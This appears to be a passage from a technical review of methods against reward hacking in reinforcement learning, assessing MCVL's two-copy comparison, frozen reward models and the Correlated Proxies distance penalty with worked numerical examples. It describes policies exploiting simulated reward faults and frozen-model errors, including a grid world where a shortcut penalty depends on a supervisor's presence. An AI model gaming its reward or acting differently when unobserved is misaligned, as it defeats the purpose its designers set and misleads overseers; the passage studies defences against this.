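4. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the program discards the experience and resets the environment.

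One test used Ant-v5 with a simulated fault that imitates a motion sensor overloading when a legged robot hits the ground hard. Whenever the total contact force exceeded 400 and the forward speed exceeded 3.5, the program added ten times the contact force to the reward. The initial experience came from random actions, which were very unlikely to trigger the fault. Over ten training runs of a million steps each, MCVL's true performance was comparable to a policy trained on the correct reward, while TD3, the standard algorithm MCVL builds on, did worse. The average run took 206 minutes instead of 68.

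This simulated fault is unusually easy to notice. It adds at least 4,000 points to a step that would otherwise earn about 4.5 for staying healthy and running at that speed. In Ant, MCVL checks an experience only if its reward differs from the prediction by at least 2 points. The real fault in Ant's contact forces changed the reward by far less than that, so it would never have triggered a check. The real fault was also present from the first step, so the initial experience would have contained it.

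The Ant result also doesn't show that comparing two copies is necessary. Opryshko and colleagues tried freezing the reward model after the initial training and using it in place of the reward. This matched training on the correct reward in five of seven tasks, including all three with simulated robots. However, in one of the ten Ant runs, the policy learned to exploit errors in the frozen model. In a grid world where the penalty for a shortcut depended on whether a supervisor was present, MCVL did well, but nine of ten runs with the frozen model did worse than the worst run with the correct reward.

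If MCVL scores each policy to within $\epsilon$ of its true return, it is guaranteed to reject every experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. But errors in the reward model add up over a test run. With $\gamma = 0.99$, runs of 100 steps and an error of up to 0.1 per step, these errors alone contribute up to 6.3 points to $\epsilon$, so the guarantee covers only losses of more than about 12.7 points.

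The method assumes that the reward model ranks intended behaviour above exploits. If a designer's reward for hovering is too high from the start, the model learns that reward and accepts experiences that lead to hovering. All but one of the experiments also used the true simulator to score the two copies.

Discarding episodes can also mislead. If the model already overrates throwing, a missed throw earns a surprisingly low reward, and the copy that learns from it throws less often. The overrated throws still score highest, so the program would reject the experience that could correct the mistake. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated model can entrench bad preferences. In one grid world, they found that discarding worked better than replacing the reward with a large penalty, because penalised examples interfered with the comparison of the two copies. This result therefore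 doesn't support discarding in other methods.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach keeps the new policy close to one that people already trust. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that designers write rewards with some ordinary behaviour in mind. It requires the coded reward to correlate with the intended one in the situations a trusted policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs when training on the coded reward lowers the intended return below the trusted policy's. This definition suits rare hidden events because the two rewards can correlate well as long as the trusted policy never makes a can vanish.

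Their remedy is to maximise

$$J_c(\pi) - \lambda\,\Delta(\mu_\pi, \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_\pi$ describes how often the new policy visits each state and takes each action there, $\mu_0$ describes the same for the trusted policy, $\Delta$ measures the difference, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Many methods compare only the policies' actions. For a robot, that can miss a lot, because releasing a can one centimetre closer to the wall is almost the same action but may leave the can on the other side of the room.

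Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the intended return improves. A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty. In four settings that don't involve robots (traffic control, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and language-model training), penalising differences in visited states worked better than penalising differences in actions.

The main objection is that the same penalty can prevent honest improvement. Suppose the trusted policy earns 10 coded points, an honest improvement earns 40 at a distance of 3 from the trusted policy, and an exploit earns 100 at a distance of 4. The honest improvement beats the trusted policy only if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is below 10, and it beats the exploit only if $\lambda$ is above 60, so no value works. If the exploit were at a distance of 20, any value between about 3.5 and 10 would work.

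Opryshko and colleagues looked for a suitable $\lambda$ in four grid worlds, using two distance measures and two ways of making the policies partly random. In one grid world, a suitable value existed in 40 to 100% of the ten runs, depending on the set-up. In the other three, one existed in at most 60% of runs, and often in none. They were testing a competitor to their own method. They also compared three finished policies without training any with the penalty. Training with the penalty could still have produced a policy somewhat better than the trusted one.

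For a robot, the trusted policy also has to be free of the fault. If it already places cans near the wall and the solver ejects some of them, staying close to that policy doesn't prevent the ejections. The penalty for moving away from it is most likely to help against exploits that leave the scene in a very unusual state, such as a ramp outside the arena. An elbow that brushes a bottle on an otherwise normal route changes few of the visited states, so a penalty small enough to allow real improvement may allow the knock too.
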